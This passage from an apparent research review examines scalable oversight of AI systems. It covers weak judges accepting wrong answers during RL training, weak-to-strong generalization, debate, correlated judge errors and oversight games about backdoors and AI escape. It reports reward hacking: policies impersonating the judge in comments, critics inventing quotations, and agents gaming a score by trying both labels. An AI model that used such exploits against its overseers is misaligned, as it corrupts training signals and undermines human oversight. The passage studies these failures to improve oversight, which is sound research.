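| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 14.9 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
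| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.39 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 46.5% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.0 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

The judge that was the same size as its policy ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, and so did one three times its policy's size. Even a judge 16 times its policy's size accepted three-quarters of them.

The size of the gap between judge and policy was also a poor guide to how quickly the judge failed. The 3B judge had a bigger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. Yet the 3B judge passed the halfway point between its initial error rate and total failure after about 26 steps, and the 7B judge after about 90. Across all twelve pairings, the eventual damage was more closely related to how well the judge initially separated right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69) than to the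 gap (−0.30). Wang cautions that twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

The exploits were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted this solution. A model of that size can normally add three numbers, but its ability to solve the problem didn't guarantee that it would check the sum.

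The conditions were harsh, because the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning and no KL penalty restrained the policies. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the experiment barely tests a weaker overseer. Training also had little room to help, since even with true answers as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points and the 0.5B policy showed no clear gain.

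### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A weak source of correction would matter less if the reward model could learn what its supervisor meant and ignore the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the early evidence for this. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

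$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, then the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large model already knows a good deal about the task from its earlier training, so weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked.

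The exception was reward modelling. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, 10% would mean an accuracy of 62%. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because the student had begun to copy the supervisor's errors. Passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models improved results on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling.

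More recent work closed most of the gap in one setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data.

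The agents got correction from the true labels as well as from the weak model, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score for how much of the gap they had recovered. Some exploited this by trying both possible labels for a test example and keeping the one that raised the score. A designer whose overseer really is weak has no such score for choosing methods. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's own preference data with a production model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

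In both studies the reward model only had to classify a fixed set of examples. Neither study trained a policy against that reward model, so neither tests what happens when training pushes a policy toward the reward model's remaining errors.

### Help from a critic

Another way to make up for a weak overseer is to give it a strong assistant. In *debate*, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker judge decides. The judge then has to assess a specific objection instead of finding the flaw alone.

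*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with five pairs of models. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its answer and nobody objects. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers.

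| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

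The judge with by far the largest disadvantage, Gemini 3 Flash, gained as much as the judge that almost matched its debater on code. In the successful pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and once a critic had joined in, the judge did much less checking of its own and summarised the critic's objection instead. Elasky and colleagues regard this pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

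They tested judges on finished answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, examined the harder case, in which the policy trains against the judge's verdicts. Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

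When the judge worked alone, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and its reward as critic was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers.

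Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the policy rebut the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy was almost the same as with the normal judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal added nothing when the judge was normal, and Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made no difference.

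A critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this, but it also keeps a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. With the weakened judge, even a critic under the word limit invented quotations and claimed that the solution was based on a misreading of the question.

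The judge also limits what an honest critic can achieve. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on true labels. It learned to identify wrong solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. So the overseer can be weaker than the policy, but it must still be able to recognise a good objection.

### More time, tools and judges

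Giving the overseer more time to think should help, and the results with the weakened judge show the effect of giving it less. But a policy can influence how the overseer uses that time. In the runs without a critic, the normal judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as training went on, and became more superficial. The judge could still think for as long as before, but the policy had learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny. A designer who relies on careful checking therefore has to enforce it, for example by requiring the judge to work out its own answer before it sees the policy's.

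Tools help only with the questions they can be used to answer. An overseer can look up a clause in the clerk's rulebook to see whether it was invented, but the rulebook can't show whether a letter of condolence is sincere.

Several judges can in principle catch far more exploits than one, but nearly all the benefit depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 5% of exploits, and a single objection is enough to reject. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same exploit about once in 8,000 times, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds falls from 92% with one judge to 0.6% with three. If instead 4% of exploits fool all three because the judges learned from similar data, that chance is at least 87%.

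AI models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Among the models compared, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This fits what Rentschler and Roberts saw when their policy found wrong solutions that most of a panel of four models endorsed.

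Judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without access to the correct ones, and found this bias in every judge, even after allowing for the models' actual accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% versus 41%).

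This counts against treating equal capability as a goal in itself. The easiest way to get an overseer as capable as the policy is to use a closely related model, but such a model is also the most likely to share the policy's blind spots. Goel and colleagues similarly found that strong models supervised by weak ones gained more when the supervisor's mistakes differed from their own. A somewhat weaker overseer with different training may therefore be a better choice than an equally capable one with the same training.

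### Whether oversight must grow with the system

Some researchers think that fixed human oversight will eventually fail. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably judge, and conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. Kenton and colleagues accept that the judge may always be weaker than the policy, and look for methods that give the judge more help as the policy becomes more capable. They think debate is more likely to keep working than repeated updates to the reward model or limits on optimisation, because the policy is its own critic, so the two improve together. This is a prediction, because their experiments cover one pair of models and one subject. Better critics are also better at misleading the judge, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling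 Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive it.

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight:

- In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge has to choose between two debaters who argue opposite sides.
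- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for hidden sabotage in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

They gave each model a rating as overseer and another as opponent, using the formula that chess players use:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

They then fitted these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by users' votes on a public leaderboard. A 400-point lead on the leaderboard corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons.

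The fitted lines give estimates of how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent with a 400-point lead in general ability. These estimates assume the overseer can work through intermediate models, each of which oversees a slightly stronger one. The success rate was 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so that figure is less encouraging than it looks.

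Intermediate models narrow the capability gap at each stage, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages works 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. In games where overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, the best number of stages rose as the capability gap widened. When the opponent had the advantage at equal ability, a single stage was usually best.

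Extra ability also helped in different ways in different games. In Debate, on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. So a wider gap in ability between overseer and opponent doesn't always make deception harder to catch, and designers have some choice of forms of oversight in which the gap matters less. However, the opponents were following instructions to misbehave and had not learned over thousands of attempts what a particular overseer misses. The experiments on training against a judge suggest that such learning makes oversight considerably harder.

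### What each task demands

#### Labelling outputs

The evidence is most direct for labelling. The labeller doesn't need to produce what the policy produces, and with a good critic it can be clearly weaker than the policy. But it must be able to tell good outputs from bad among those the policy now writes, including the ones the policy has learned to make persuasive. Neither the labeller's size nor its accuracy on old examples shows that it can do this.

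As with rule-based checkers, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In the three pairs where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, it reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged.

Designers may also need a capable labeller for only a small share of the outputs, as the 1% of true answers in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments suggests. Designers could have experts label a random sample and a weaker judge label the rest, as long as the policy can't tell which outputs the experts will see.

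#### Approving updates

A labeller only has to decide whether one reply is good, but an overseer approving a new reward function has to judge whether any reply the policy might find would earn undeserved credit. Checking a given reply may be easier than writing it, but the overseer has no similar advantage when checking a claim about every possible reply.

An overseer can veto the updates it doesn't understand, but it must be able to recognize them, which is difficult because exploits often look familiar. The judge that accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28 had no reason to flag simple addition as beyond its understanding. A veto also leaves the old reward function in place, along with any flaws the update was meant to fix. The policy will keep exploiting those flaws if it keeps training, so a veto is safe only if it also pauses the policy's training.

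The overseer has an advantage when a bad update rewards many exploits, because recognising any one of them is enough to reject it. If an update rewards ten exploits and the overseer has an independent 20% chance of spotting each, it rejects the update 89% of the time. The advantage disappears if the designers fix only the exploit that the overseer found and submit the update again. After enough rounds, the only exploits left are those the overseer can't recognise, so it approves the update.

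Designers can make the overseer's task easier by training a trial copy of the policy on the proposed reward and having the overseer inspect its replies. These may include exploits the overseer might never have imagined, although a short trial may miss some that longer training would find. The case for near-equal capability is strongest for approving reward updates, but it is also least tested there, since no published experiment seems to vary the capability of the overseer that approves them.

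#### Enforcing a cap

Enforcing a numerical limit requires almost no capability. A short program can check that no correction exceeds $b$, stop training when the KL divergence reaches its limit, or restore the original policy on a schedule. As long as the policy can't alter the program, its arguments can't change the limit, however clever the policy is.

Choosing the limit is a different matter. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move from its reference when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, from a policy that moves at most $K$ nats then satisfies

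$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms come from separate limits. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of a reference that is independent of the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average.

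Moving further than $\log(1+2pM)$ nats therefore can't raise the guaranteed ceiling and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons and $p = 0.001$, this limit is 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter labeller and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, Aouad and colleagues found that growth with the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

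A designer can estimate such a cap without understanding the policy's outputs, but the theory assumes that any errors in the labels are random. If the help-desk raters always prefer apologies, each new batch of labels reinforces the reward model's error. It also seems to justify a looser cap, because the formula counts the comparisons and can't detect the bias. Someone who can tell an apology from a correct answer still has to check the labels.
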